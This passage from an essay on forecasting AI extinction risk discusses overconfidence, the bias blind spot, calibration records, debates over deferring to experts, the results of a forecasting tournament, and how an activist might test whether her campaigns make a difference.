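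Predicting the future of AI is extremely hard, so on this account people should overrate their own forecasts while expecting others to forecast better than they do. Activists may be an exception, because people who join a cause that most others ignore have usually concluded that they can see something others can't, and people who start movements seldom rate themselves below average.

Overprecision is the most persistent of the three. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer, and about 43 per cent of the ranges did not contain it. Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 was also wrong, even though it spanned fifteen years. One miss can't show that someone is overprecise, but a long series of misses would.

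Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) studied the bias blind spot, the tendency to think that other people are more biased than oneself. They described several well-known thinking errors to participants and asked how prone they were to each, and how prone other people were. Participants with higher cognitive ability had blind spots just as large, and sometimes slightly larger. Those with smaller blind spots were no better at avoiding the errors themselves.

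Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) developed a more thorough measure of the blind spot and also found that it had little to do with intelligence. People with a large blind spot paid less attention to advice and gained less from training against a different bias. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) confirmed the blind spot in a replication but didn't retest its link with intelligence.

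*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, reports that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy and that accurate forecasters tended to stay accurate. So a clever activist may well forecast better than average, but still be unable to tell when a bias is distorting a particular forecast. A written record of the activist's forecasts can reveal biases that introspection misses.

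Some rationalists have kept such records. They care a great deal about being well calibrated, which means that things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. An early LessWrong survey asked when Newton published the *Principia* and how sure respondents were of being close. Those who were very confident were right less often than they expected. One question is a poor test, because if a popular guess is wrong, everyone who made it looks overconfident. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, graded dozens of his own predictions each year from 2014 and was fairly well calibrated. Most were about politics or his own life over the next twelve months, and someone who is well calibrated about those can still be very wrong about extinction.

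### Whether to defer

Alexander had previously put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, about 11 times the estimate of the tournament's AI experts and 87 times that of its superforecasters. When he discussed the results on Astral Codex Ten, he asked whether he was obliged to change his mind.

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has worked on biological risks, would say yes. In a 2017 essay defending epistemic modesty, he argued that people should believe what the relevant experts and their own intellectual equals would believe on balance, and give their own view no more weight than any other of similar quality. For example, if two diners who are equally good at arithmetic split a bill and get different answers, neither has reason to prefer their own just because it is theirs. People can still work things out for themselves and report their conclusions, since otherwise there would be no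 opinions to average, but they should keep those conclusions separate from the beliefs they act on.

Yudkowsky attacked this view the same year in *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thought people should ask whether anyone in a position to correct a mistake would gain by doing so. A stock price is hard to beat because a trader who spots an error can make money from it. He had believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and that its officials would not suffer personally if they were wrong. He took Japan's growth after the bank changed course in 2013 as confirmation. He also objected that modesty requires sensible people to distrust themselves because cranks feel sure too. He argued that people who are dreaming may not know it, but that this doesn't mean people who are awake can't know they are awake.

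The Bank of Japan is a weaker example than it looks, because several economists had been saying the same thing as Yudkowsky. He had chosen between experts, which is much easier than overruling them all. Lewis's rule doesn't specify which experts to follow, and the tournament produced two different estimates, 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* discussed Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. Thirteen of its members had given a 25 per cent chance that AI with the wrong goals would take over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first.

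A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also noticed that Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and perhaps Peter Wildeford had done especially well in Alexander's prediction contests, and that all three were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that three was a tiny sample and that the choice of names might reflect the community they came from.

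A reader who has chosen whom to trust must still decide how to combine the estimates. If Alexander had given the AI experts' 3 per cent the same weight as his own 33 per cent, a simple average would have brought him to 18 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, would have given 11 per cent. He moved to between 20 and 25 per cent, and joked that the experts and superforecasters had set him an example by refusing to defer to each other. He had been more willing to defer until he read McCluskey's account, which suggested that many participants were new to the subject and relied on arguments Alexander had already rejected.

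The case for deferring to forecasters is strongest when they have a record that anyone can check. An amateur should defer to superforecasters on next year's elections. Deferring to them on AI in 2022 would have meant giving AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning an olympiad gold medal, though deferring to Yudkowsky in 2001 would have been worse. The case is weaker for extinction, where nobody has a record.

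### What a track record can test

Commitment to this cause rests on three beliefs: that the danger is real, that it is near, and that one's own actions reduce it. The resolved questions bear most directly on the second. They show that AI advanced faster than either group expected, so anyone who was calm because they expected slow progress should now be more concerned.

These results are much weaker evidence about whether the danger is real. After the tournament, FRI asked participants how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6. So even if the superforecasters accepted that the technology would arrive by then, the experts' estimate would still be six times as high. The two groups would still disagree about whether people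 would manage to control such machines and whether machines that escaped control could kill nearly everyone, and scores on a mathematics test can't settle either question.

There is almost no evidence on the third belief. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to distribute $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these threats. Two people can therefore disagree tenfold about the risk and still send their next donation to the same field. But the participants did not have to say whether the money would help, and Hadshar warns that the size of a risk doesn't matter if nothing can be done about it.

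An activist could test part of that question. Suppose she works on ten bills and believes that each would have a 20 per cent chance of passing without her campaign and a 50 per cent chance with it. If she writes that down beforehand and five of them pass, she has some evidence of an effect, because five or more would pass only about 3 per cent of the time if her campaigns made no difference. She would have to choose the bills before she could tell which were popular, and have someone who doesn't work with her estimate the 20 per cent. She still wouldn't know from the result whether the new laws had made AI any safer.
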